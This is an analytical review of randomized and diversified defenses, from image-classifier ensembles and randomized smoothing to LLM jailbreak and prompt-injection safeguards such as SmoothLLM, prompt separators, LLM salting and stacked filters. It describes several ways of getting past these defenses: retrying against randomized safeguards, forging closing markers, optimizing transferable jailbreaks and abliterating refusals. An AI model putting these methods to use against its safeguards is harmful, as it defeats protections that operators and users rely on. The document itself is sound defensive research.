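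Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network was completely vulnerable to attacks made for it but withstood about 87% of attacks made for the others. If targeting one network were the best possible attack, a random choice among the three would be right about 58% of the time. Under ARC, it was right 15% of the time. For most pictures, then, a single alteration could fool at least two of the networks, even though attacks made for one rarely fooled the others. The failure of existing attacks to transfer is therefore weak evidence that no transferable attack exists.

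### When does choosing at random help?

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers is better than either alone. Let η₁ and η₂ be the two classifiers' error rates under attack. Let P be the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same alteration. Randomizing helps if, and only if,

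P > |η₁ − η₂|.

When this holds, the defender should use each classifier half the time, which gives an error rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. Otherwise the defender should always use the better one. No uneven mixture beats both options, because each alteration either fools a classifier or doesn't. In the two-filter game the attacks had intermediate chances of success, so the best mix there was uneven.

For example, suppose attackers can fool one classifier on 50% of pictures and the other on 60%. If P is 20%, an even mixture has an error rate of 45%, which beats both. If P is only 5%, the mixture's error rate is 52.5%, so the defender should use the first classifier alone.

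This explains why Pinot and colleagues' mixtures failed. Their second classifier had almost no resistance of its own, so η₂ was about 100%. The first classifier in the CIFAR-10 test had an error rate of 54.3% under attack, so P had to exceed 45.7%. This means that on at least 84% of the pictures where an attacker could fool the first classifier, there had to be no single alteration that fooled both.

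The 2023 paper also shows that a mixture of m classifiers, each with error rate η, cannot have an error rate below η/m. A mixture can reach that limit only if no alteration fools more than one classifier. An adversarially trained network in the study had 42% accuracy under attack, an error rate of 58%. Five equally good networks could in theory reduce the error rate to 11.6%, for an accuracy of 88%. A random choice among five separately trained networks achieved 45.8% accuracy, because shared weaknesses eliminated nearly all of the possible benefit.

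Dbouk and Shanbhag raised the figure to 47.4% by training each new network on attacks against the whole mixture, including the new network itself. With four networks, their random mixture and a fixed ensemble that averages the scores of all its networks were each right about 46% of the time, so randomness added almost no robustness in this comparison. The random mixture needed only a quarter as much computation, because it ran one network per picture instead of four.

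Researchers continue to propose similar designs. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) regularly changes the models used to detect false sensor readings and combines the decisions of several. Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, combine an ensemble with random selection of classifiers. But *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) concludes that some 9,000 papers on image classifiers had produced no satisfactory long-term defense. Breaking new defenses may also soon take less expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well AI can do it unaided.

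### Noise that comes with a proof

In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the picture slightly, most noisy copies of the altered picture could just as easily have come from the original, so the mix of answers can't change much.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, put a number on this. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an alteration of size α can change the probability of any answer by at most

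2Φ(α/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than z. When α and σ are both 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. If the classifier gives the right answer on 90% of noisy copies of the original, it must therefore give it on more than 51% of noisy copies of the altered picture. The right answer stays the most common one, whatever alteration of that size the attacker chooses.

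The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so a better attack method like ARC can't invalidate it. Random resizing had no such guarantee. It made the gradient harder to compute, but it didn't rule out inputs that the classifier would get wrong under nearly all the random transformations.

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues' classifiers recognized more than 82% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, but their guaranteed accuracy against alterations of size 0.5 was only 45%.

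Drawing fresh noise for every request can also help an attacker who keeps trying. If a picture fools the classifier on 20% of draws, submitting it ten times gives the attacker an 89% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) compared ordinary smoothing with a version that always gives the same answer to the same picture. The ordinary version's accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts, while the fixed version's did not change. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a defender can choose enough random draws in advance, take a majority vote and keep nearly the same robustness. But a picture that fools the fixed version fools it every time, so anyone with a copy of the picture can use it.

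Smoothing's guarantee also holds only if the attacker changes the input by a limited amount. That limit makes sense for a picture that has to look normal to a person. But someone trying to get past a language model's safeguard can rewrite the whole request, so a guarantee about small changes would cover only a few of the things they might try.

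## Does changing the safeguard at every request stop jailbreaks?

Several defenses for language models change something at random for every request, such as the characters the model sees, the model that answers, or the markers around a user's text. They can stop ready-made attacks that fail when a few characters change. Persuasive requests survive such changes much more often, and an attacker who is refused can send the same request again, which may get through under a different random choice.

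### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied randomized smoothing to text. The defense makes several copies of each prompt, often ten, and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy. A separate check, which may just look for common refusal phrases, decides whether each answer is a refusal, and the user receives an answer of the more common kind.

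Let α be the chance that the model refuses one altered copy of a jailbreak. With an even number of copies, N, the defense works if the model refuses at least half of them. The probability of this is the sum of

C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 to N.

The vote amplifies the model's tendency to refuse or answer the altered copies. A vote over ten copies blocks the jailbreak 99.4% of the time if the model refuses 80% of them, but only 15% of the time if it refuses 30%, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove a general condition for the vote to succeed in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. For ten copies and a 95% success rate, the condition requires the model to refuse 89% of copies, although an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough.

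SmoothLLM therefore depends on jailbreaks being fragile, as adversarial suffixes are. Suffixes from GCG, a widely used program for generating them, got past Vicuna 98% of the time and Llama 2 51% of the time. Randomly replacing a tenth of a suffix's characters reduced both rates to below 1%, as did SmoothLLM with more than six copies.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM doesn't provide, so they optimized suffixes against a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM and then used them on the real defense. These suffixes worked no better than ones made for an undefended model. That is encouraging, but the test covers only one, fragile kind of attack.

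PAIR is a harder test. In this attack, one language model keeps rewriting a request to make it more persuasive to another. Lin and colleagues first reused PAIR prompts made for undefended models, then let PAIR work directly against the defended ones:

| Success rate of PAIR | No defense | SmoothLLM, reused prompts | SmoothLLM, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 98% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 6% | 8% |
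| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 24% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 34% | 40% |

Adapting the attack helped slightly on all four models. PAIR is quick and makes few attempts, so a more patient attacker would probably do better. The results for GPT-3.5 differ sharply from those of Robey and colleagues, who reported that SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success on that model by a factor of 29. On Vicuna, both teams found that SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success.

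Random typing errors also make ordinary requests harder for the model to follow. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy at following precise instructions from 63% to 44%, and Qwen2.5's from 62% to 31%. Robey and colleagues found smaller losses on a test of common-sense reasoning when they changed only 5% of characters. Llama 2's accuracy, for example, fell from 77% to 70%. The company also has to run the model once for every copy of the request.

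*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which Robey co-wrote, reports that altering characters gives only moderate protection against PAIR and reduces usefulness too much. It proposes rewording the prompt in ways that keep its meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, and voting over the model's responses. Lin and colleagues alter characters in each copy of the prompt and then reword it. The best version of their defense held the adaptive attack's success rate to 22% on Vicuna and 16% on GPT-3.5, which still followed instructions with 61% accuracy.

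But Erase-and-Check, a defense with no randomness, did even better against the adaptive attack. It systematically deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains for harmful requests. PAIR succeeded against it 12% of the time on Vicuna and 10% on GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's accuracy at following instructions fell to 47%.

Voting can also make jailbreaks more successful. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested SmoothLLM on six newer open-weight models with 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. The average success rate rose from 13% to 15%, and the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Changing a few letters in a role-play scenario doesn't change its meaning, so the vote mostly reproduced what each model would have done anyway.

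### Random models and random settings

A company could also vary which model answers. In *Jailbreaker in Jail*, Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023) built a system that collects answers from several chatbots, filters out unsafe and unhelpful ones, and picks at random from the rest. In a test with eight chatbots and existing attack prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to zero and the refusal rate from 50% to zero.

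The filter probably provides most of the protection. Suppose three of eight chatbots would give a harmful answer to a certain prompt. Picking one at random without a filter would let the attack succeed 37.5% of the time. With a filter that catches every harmful answer, the random choice adds no safety, because all the remaining answers are safe.

For each request, *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) randomly changes a single model's system prompt and the settings that control how it picks words. A language model writes by giving each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. A setting called temperature determines how often it picks unlikely words, and other settings restrict it to the most likely ones. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no extra runs of the model.

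The researchers tested FlexLLM on five models with seven billion parameters each, reusing attack prompts from an earlier project. FlexLLM cut the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 33% to 15% on Dolphin, a model without safety restrictions, from 9% to 3% on Vicuna, and from 3% to 1% on Llama 2. No prompt succeeded against the other two models, Guanaco and Falcon, even without a defense, so FlexLLM could not improve their results.

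A second experiment suggests that randomness contributed little. Averaged over all the models and attacks, the success rate was 15% with random settings and 16% with fixed ones. It fell to 4% with the full defense, which also weights some settings more heavily and uses system prompts that did well in earlier tests. It is unclear how the weighting helps, because the published procedure tries each setting on harmful requests and then lowers the probability of choosing the settings that produced refusals, which seems backwards. The paper also reports the same four success rates for Dolphin in two places but assigns them to different attacks, so only their average is usable.

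FlexLLM's adaptive test was narrow. Chen and colleagues considered an attacker who tells the model not to apologize, which could confuse the process that chooses the settings. They tried this with two attacks on Llama 2. Neither succeeded, but neither had succeeded on that model without a defense either.

Reused prompts can fail even when the safeguard involves no randomness. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed rule to insert punctuation at set points in every prompt. Across 33 models and 22 types of attack, the most common harmfulness score fell from 10 out of 10 to 2. The average score for answers to harmless questions fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.35.

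Reš and colleagues distinguish attackers who don't know about the defense, attackers who know one exists, and attackers who know the exact rule. They tested only the first kind and claim no protection against the third, who could keep revising a prompt until it worked with the punctuation in place. Random choices should be most useful against that third kind, so a test with reused prompts can't show whether the randomness in a defense is worth having.

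### Markers around untrusted text

The closest match to memory randomization is a defense against prompt injection. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, often has to read text from strangers, such as emails and web pages, that may contain commands. A developer can place markers around the text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the markers can write a fake closing marker, so whatever follows seems to come from the developer. As with the random tags on database commands, honest users never need to know the markers, so the developer can change them.

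*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* calls its version of this defense Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. For each request, it picks a pair of markers, called separators, from a pool of 84. Suppose an attacker knows the whole pool of n separators but not which one is in use. A correct guess defeats the defense. A wrong guess may work too, because the model sometimes obeys commands inside the markers. If that happens with probability p, each attempt succeeds with probability

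1/n + p(n − 1)/n.

The designers started with 100 separators, discarded the weak ones and had a language model generate variations on the rest, until p averaged at most 5% against strong attacks. With 84 separators, the formula gives the attacker at most a 6.1% chance of success. A million separators would reduce this limit only to 5%, because the chance can't fall below p however many separators there are. By contrast, making memory addresses harder to guess keeps helping, because an exploit that uses the wrong address almost always fails.

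The separators' design affects p. Long separators with repeated symbols and explicit begin and end labels worked best, while emoji separators never got p below 10%. The wording of the instructions mattered even more. In a test on GPT-3.5 with the same pool of separators, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five wordings and 95% with the worst.

With the best wording and separators, 1,200 attack texts succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. Role-play attacks succeeded on Llama 33% of the time, far above its average. The designers left adaptive attacks to future work.

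The pool of 84 is public, and the defense may reuse a separator that leaked in an earlier answer. *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) instead generates a new separator pair for every request from the time, a session number and a random number. One attack combined disguised spelling with a sense of urgency. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new method reduced its success rate from 88% to 38% over 100 attempts. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rate fell from 45% to 38%, which was not statistically significant.

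Unpredictability may not explain the drop on Llama. The attack was a fixed text and no separators leaked during the test, so the attack couldn't have exploited a reused separator. The new separators also all share a long, labeled format that many of the old ones lacked, and the earlier work had shown that format matters. Testing a single fixed separator in the new format would show how much changing the separator at every request adds.

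The extension's clearest benefit is limiting the damage from leaks. One attack made the model reveal its separators in 47% of attempts when they came from the pool, and in none when they were made new for each request. When an attack simply asked the model to repeat its separators, the model always did, with either method. But a separator made for one request is useless to an attacker by the time it appears in the answer.

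### The lucky draw

A low success rate per attempt protects a system only if attackers get few attempts. Suppose a safeguard is randomized independently for each request, and a prompt gets past it one time in 20. The chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so an attacker who can send the prompt 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once.

In this situation, running several safeguards on each request is much better than picking one. Suppose the company has many safeguards, each of which the prompt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of passing on each try. Suppose also that each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, again independently:

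| Rule for answering a request | Attacker succeeds within 10 tries | Within 50 tries | Within 1,000 tries | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random safeguard allows it | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% | 1% |
| At least two of three allow it | 7% | 30% | 99.9% | 0.03% |
| All three allow it | 0.1% | 0.6% | 12% | 3% |

Requiring all three safeguards to approve a request reduces the attacker's chance per try from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,000, but triples both the checks and the false refusals. The two-of-three rule blocks fewer harmless requests than a single safeguard does, but an attacker who can make a thousand attempts will still get through.

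These figures are optimistic because real safeguards tend to share weaknesses. If a persona jailbreak passes all of them every time, the attacker succeeds on the first try under any of these rules. If every safeguard always catches a prompt, repeating it is pointless. Retrying helps when a prompt is blocked only some of the time, and randomizing a safeguard can create more such prompts. A prompt that one fixed safeguard would always block may get through if the company sometimes uses a weaker one.

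Limits on attempts help most when the chance per try is already small. If the company closes an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker with a 1 in 20 chance per try succeeds with 40% of accounts and needs two or three on average. An attacker with a 1 in 8,000 chance needs about 800. Lowering the limit to three blocked requests would make the attacker with a 1 in 20 chance use only seven accounts on average, and it would close more honest users' accounts.

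Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page doesn't need to retry, because the safeguard is randomized separately for each agent that reads the page. If the attack works 2% of the time and 1,000 agents read the page, about 20 will follow the injected instructions. Per-request randomness protects most of the agents, as memory randomization would have protected most servers from a worm that had one guess at each, but the attacker may need only a few agents.

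An attacker can also use repetition to search for better prompts, by sending each version several times, estimating how often it passes, and keeping the versions that pass most often. This is a slower form of the averaging that defeated random resizing of images, but it needs no gradients. The search should eventually favor prompts that work against nearly every draw of the safeguard, which the attacker can then share.

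The company could keep attackers from getting a new random choice by resending the same prompt if it used a secret key to derive the choice from the prompt. The same prompt would always get the same treatment, but changing a comma would produce a new draw. If the company instead fixed the choice for each account or deployment, neither resending nor rewording a prompt would change the variant it faced. However, an attacker whose account had a weak variant could keep exploiting it.

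## Can each deployment refuse in its own way?

Many companies build products on the same few language models and change them very little. A shop's customer-service bot and a bank's document assistant may run the same open-weight model. An attacker can download that model, develop a jailbreak on it in private, and then use it against both companies. If each company ran its own lasting variant of the model, the attacker's copy would no longer match either deployment.

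### Ordinary customization

Most companies already customize a model a little, by writing their own system prompt or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of their own task. *One Leak Away* tested whether this stops jailbreaks, using eight open models and five fine-tuned versions of each, for tasks such as programming and school mathematics. The attacker had the original model and could fine-tune other versions of it, but couldn't send the target any requests before the final attempt.

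The attack revised each prompt until it jailbroke the original model. It favored revisions that changed the model's internal activity in ways that had predicted transfer to four of the five fine-tuned versions. The researchers then tested the prompts on the fifth. The prompts succeeded 70% of the time on versions of Llama 2 7B and 89% on versions of DeepSeek 7B. Further training on human feedback lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points, and system prompts that reminded the model to behave responsibly lowered it by 2 to 5 points.

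### LLM salting

*Locking it down*, by Vörös of the security company Sophos, proposed a more deliberate change in October 2025, called LLM salting. It changes the part of the model that Vörös thinks jailbreaks depend on. He compares a reusable jailbreak to the precomputed tables of password hashes that salts made useless.

That part is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. It is the difference between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests, and adversarial suffixes exploit it.

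Vörös found that ordinary fine-tuning barely moves this direction, which may be why so many jailbreaks survive it. LLM salting moves it on purpose, by fine-tuning the model to minimize the sum of two terms:

- The first term is the usual prediction error, measured on a mix of 90% ordinary instructions and 10% harmful requests. It keeps the model's answers coherent and keeps it refusing what it refused before.
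- The second term is a penalty that grows when the model's activity on a harmful request lines up with the original refusal direction. It applies only in layers 16 to 20 of the model's processing, where the alignment was closest when the model refused.

To do well on both terms, the model has to keep refusing but with different internal activity.

Vörös tested salting on 300 suffix jailbreaks that worked on the original Llama 2 7B and 300 that worked on the original Vicuna 7B. On Llama 2, about 40 to 60% still worked after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data or a change of system prompt, but only 2.75% worked after salting. On Vicuna, 1.35% worked after salting. Salting did not measurably change the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Vörös does not report how often the salted models refused harmless requests, which MMLU does not measure.

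He chose suffixes that worked on the original models, so almost any change to those models would have made some of the suffixes fail. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is therefore more informative, and it suggests that the penalty made a large difference.

But these suffixes were easy to break. A new system prompt stopped roughly half of them, but very few of the prompts in *One Leak Away*, which the attacker had optimized to transfer. That study also tested circuit breakers, a defense that, like salting, retrains a model to change its internal activity on harmful requests. Circuit breakers lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B only from 70% to 55%. Salting might do better, but nobody seems to have tested it against prompts like these.

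### A salt with no random number

A password salt is a random number, but neither of the two terms in LLM salting contains one. The penalty moves the model away from the old refusal direction without specifying a new one, so two companies that salt the same model could end up with similar models. Vörös suspects that salting roughly reverses the direction, so that a suffix designed to push the model away from refusal pushes it toward refusal instead. If every salted copy does this, the only variants are the original and the reversed one, and the salt has one bit of entropy.

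Vörös compared salted models with the originals but not with one another, so it is unclear how many distinct variants his method can produce. A defender could instead choose a random new direction for each deployment. A model's internal activity has thousands of dimensions, so there are many directions to choose from. But a new direction helps against text jailbreaks only if it changes how the model responds to them.

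The evidence is thin in other ways too. Both models are small and date from 2023, and suffixes don't work well on most current models. Vörös leaves larger models and other attacks to future work, and there seems to be no published replication.

Salting may also work less well against other jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred better when they also shifted the model's activity at right angles to the refusal direction, and the salting penalty does not directly address such shifts. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B that governs refusal and several smaller ones that represent features such as role-playing and hypothetical stories. A persona jailbreak might work through those smaller directions.

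Every suffix in Vörös's test came from the unsalted models, so the test had no adaptive attacker. Someone who obtained the salted weights could optimize new suffixes on them. If the company keeps the weights private, attackers won't have the exact copy that programs such as GCG need to compute gradients. PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a request, would still work because it needs only the model's answers.

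### A variant with a secret key

*One Leak Away* proposes a defense that does have a key. Before fine-tuning an open model, the company uses the key to shuffle some of the model's internal units and rescale some of its internal signals, in ways that cancel out. The model still responds exactly as before, but fine-tuning starts from different weights. This lowered the attack's success rate from 70% to 18% on Llama 2 7B and from 89% to 31% on DeepSeek 7B, with no noticeable loss of usefulness.

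The researchers also tried guessing the key. For each guess, they fine-tuned a new practice copy, which took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. The best of ten guesses had an average success rate of 30% across three models. Guessing helped little, because attackers who ignored the key did almost as well.

It is not obvious why the defense works. The shuffled and rescaled model is exactly as vulnerable to text jailbreaks as the original, so all the protection must come from the later fine-tuning. Shuffling should make no difference even after fine-tuning, because training treats the units alike and would produce the same model with its units in a different order. Rescaling could matter because it changes how strongly training affects different parts of the model. Testing each step alone would settle this. The defense's evaluation also assumed that the attacker could not try anything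 on the target beforehand, though anyone can do so with a public chatbot.

### Attackers who can reach several variants

An attacker with access to several variants can look for one jailbreak that works on all of them. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) showed that this can work well even for image jailbreaks, which rarely transfer between models. They used nine closely related versions of a model that accepts images, differing in details such as extra training data or more rounds of training. An image optimized against one version transferred only partly to the others. Transfer improved as they optimized against more versions, and an image optimized against eight usually worked almost perfectly on the ninth.

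In another test, Schaeffer and colleagues needed about as many steps to find an image that jailbroke eight different models as to find one that jailbroke a single model. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that attacks on image classifiers also follow the trend, with success on an unfamiliar classifier rising steadily with the number of classifiers the attacker optimizes against.

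One of the nine versions, which the researchers had trained in two stages instead of one, withstood images optimized against all eight others. The two-stage training protected it better than extra data or extra rounds protected the rest, though nobody had predicted this.

How many variants would a company need? Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidate jailbreaks works on every variant. Each of the others has an independent 3% chance of working on any particular variant, which is close to the rate at which the old suffixes survived salting on Llama 2. The attacker tests each candidate on one variant after another:

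| Variants the candidate has beaten | Chance that it works on all variants |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 97% |

An attacker with access to three variants can recognize a jailbreak that works on every variant, whether the company has ten or ten million. The company can only make such jailbreaks rarer, either by making its variants differ in ways that affect which jailbreaks work or by improving the safeguard.

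The number of variants matters more when no jailbreak works on all of them. Suppose an attacker has to develop a separate jailbreak for each variant and can access ten variants. The attacker can break every deployment if the company has only those ten, but just 1% of deployments if it has 1,000 variants, each used by the same number of deployments. Attackers can also pool their jailbreaks, so the company needs many more variants than they can reach together.

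Real variants probably fall somewhere between these two cases. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose measuring where they fall with a score, defined as the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group. With 100 deployments and a chosen share of 90%, the score would be 0.03 if it took three prompts to break that share, and 0.9 if each prompt broke only one deployment. To estimate the score, they find an attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest.

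The researchers tried this on programs that recognize handwritten digits. Programs that differed only in their random starting numbers scored lower than programs that also differed in design and training. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on labels from a single teacher program. Breaking 85% of them took far fewer distinct attacks than before, although each program was about as hard to break individually. Language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus showed the same pattern, scoring lower than the models they were built from.

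These results suggest that if a company makes all its variants from one model with one recipe, a handful of prompts could jailbreak all of them, even if it has 1,000 sets of weights. Testing the variants one at a time would not reveal this.

### Who controls the variants?

A provider that serves everyone through one interface has few natural variants of its model, so it would have to create them for each customer or region. Regional variants would be cheaper, but there would be few of them, and an attacker might reach most of them by opening accounts in different places. Attackers would find it harder to collect variants made for each customer, but the provider would have to store and run many models, including models for customers who seldom use them.

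*AlienLM* (2026) is designed for privacy, but it gives some idea of the retraining time and loss in performance to expect. It trains a model to work with text that each customer scrambles with a secret key. A new key takes hours of retraining. Models trained for a single key averaged 51 points on a set of benchmarks, while one model trained for five keys averaged 41. Salting should be easier, because customers would still write in ordinary language. *AlienLM* suggests sharing one main model and giving each key a small add-on, which might also work for salting.

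A business that uses a provider's model can usually write its own system prompt and may be able to fine-tune the model. But the business doesn't control the provider's classifiers, and it can't choose a new refusal direction unless the provider offers salting.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can salt its copy, keep the salted weights secret, and make a new variant if a jailbreak leaks. But this protects only the company's own service, because anyone else can download the original model and remove its refusals.

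The usual way to do this is abliteration, which calculates the refusal direction and edits the weights so the model can no longer produce activity along it. The method needs a small set of prompts and no training, and free tools automate it. According to *Decoy Direction Optimization*, thousands of models altered this way are available online.

A developer can try to prevent abliteration before releasing a model, but everyone then downloads the same variant. *Decoy Direction Optimization* plants a false signal for attackers to remove. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the success rate of standard abliteration from 85% to 1.8%. An attacker who repeated the calculation, removing one direction after another, raised the rate to 65%.

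In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes and adjusts the rest of the model to recognize them. This is closer to a true salt, but Truong notes that it is pointless if attackers can get the original weights, so it can't protect models that developers have already released. The defense made Gemma 2 9B much harder to abliterate, but the model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%. Llama 3 8B lost only about one point on the same test.

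Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, report that under earlier defenses, harmful and harmless requests still produce different activity inside the model, so an attacker can find a usable direction again with new prompts or at another layer. Salting probably has the same weakness. Their method trains the model to make the two kinds of activity overlap along the refusal direction while still refusing harmful requests. It had the best average score of seven defenses across eight models, but they did not test it against attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples, which anyone with the weights can also do.

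## Do stacked safeguards fail on different attacks?

A company can run several different safeguards in the same deployment instead of giving each deployment a different one. A jailbreak then has to get past all of them. This helps less the more often the safeguards miss the same prompts.

Suppose two safeguards check every prompt and either one can block it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of jailbreaks that each one misses. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss prompts independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. From the definition of correlation, the share of jailbreaks that gets past both is

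p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two safeguards each miss 10% of jailbreaks and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of jailbreaks get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, the share rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

| Correlation between misses | Past both, if each misses 10% | Past both, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
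| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A second safeguard still helps as long as it catches something the first one misses. But when safeguards tend to miss the same jailbreaks, more get past both than if their failures were independent, and the same correlation increases that number by a larger factor when the safeguards are good. If each misses only 1% of jailbreaks, a correlation of 0.1 lets through eleven times as many as independent failures would.

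For harmless requests, it is better if the safeguards' mistakes overlap. If two safeguards each wrongly block 1% of these requests, together they block 1.99% when their mistakes are independent, but 1.4% when the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Engineers who calculated its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests.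 The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened on only about 127 if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

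The students had made the same subtle mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer once the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally made the fairly mild claim that the method might still work but could be less reliable than if the versions failed independently.

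Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in a required check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs checked the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

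Even so, majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very bad program, which two sound ones could outvote. Voting doesn't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share. About 32% of the possible trios still failed, on roughly 416 inputs each, about as often as most of the faulty programs failed on their own.

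### Protections that cancel each other

Defenses can also interfere with one another. The software company Galois worked on systems that, like *N-Variant Systems*, run several variants of a program side by side and monitor them for differences. Galois' *Automated Software Diversity* explains why it can be badly wrong to estimate an attack's probability of beating N variants as P^N, where P is its probability of beating one.

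An attacker might use a buffer overflow to replace a return address with the address of a function they want to run. The defender has shuffled the code, so that function is at a different address in each of two variants. Both variants receive the same input, and the return address is the same distance from the buffer in both, so the attacker can put only one address there. That address is wrong for at least one variant, which then misbehaves, and the monitor detects this.

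If the defender also shuffles the variables on each variant's stack, the distance from the buffer to the return address differs between the variants. One long input can then contain both addresses, each placed where the right variant will read it. Both variants run the attacker's function, and the monitor detects no difference between them. The second kind of randomness has removed the protection the first one gave. Galois recommends including two variants with the same data layout but different code layouts.

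*Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) gives several examples of combinations that attackers can beat even though each technique is sound on its own. Testing each technique separately would not have revealed the problem.

### Seven safeguards around a small model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for similar problems in safeguards for language models. They used two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, and seven safeguards:

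- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a simple statistical check for odd-looking text
- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers
- a probe on one of the protected model's middle layers
- a probe on one of its early layers
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- SmoothLLM, which votes over altered copies of the prompt

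They attacked each safeguard separately with 100 harmful requests and two automated, adaptive methods. One was a genetic search that put stock sentences in front of each request and kept recombining the most successful ones. In the other, as in PAIR, a language model kept rewriting its own prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past two safeguards, using a different prompt for each?
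- Do the two safeguards miss the same prompts?
- How often can an attacker who targets the whole stack get through?

Two safeguards can fail on the same question without failing on the same prompt. An attacker might get a question about poisons past a filter with one prompt and past a guard model with another, even though the filter would have blocked the second prompt and the guard model the first. The formula for two safeguards applies only when both receive the same prompt.

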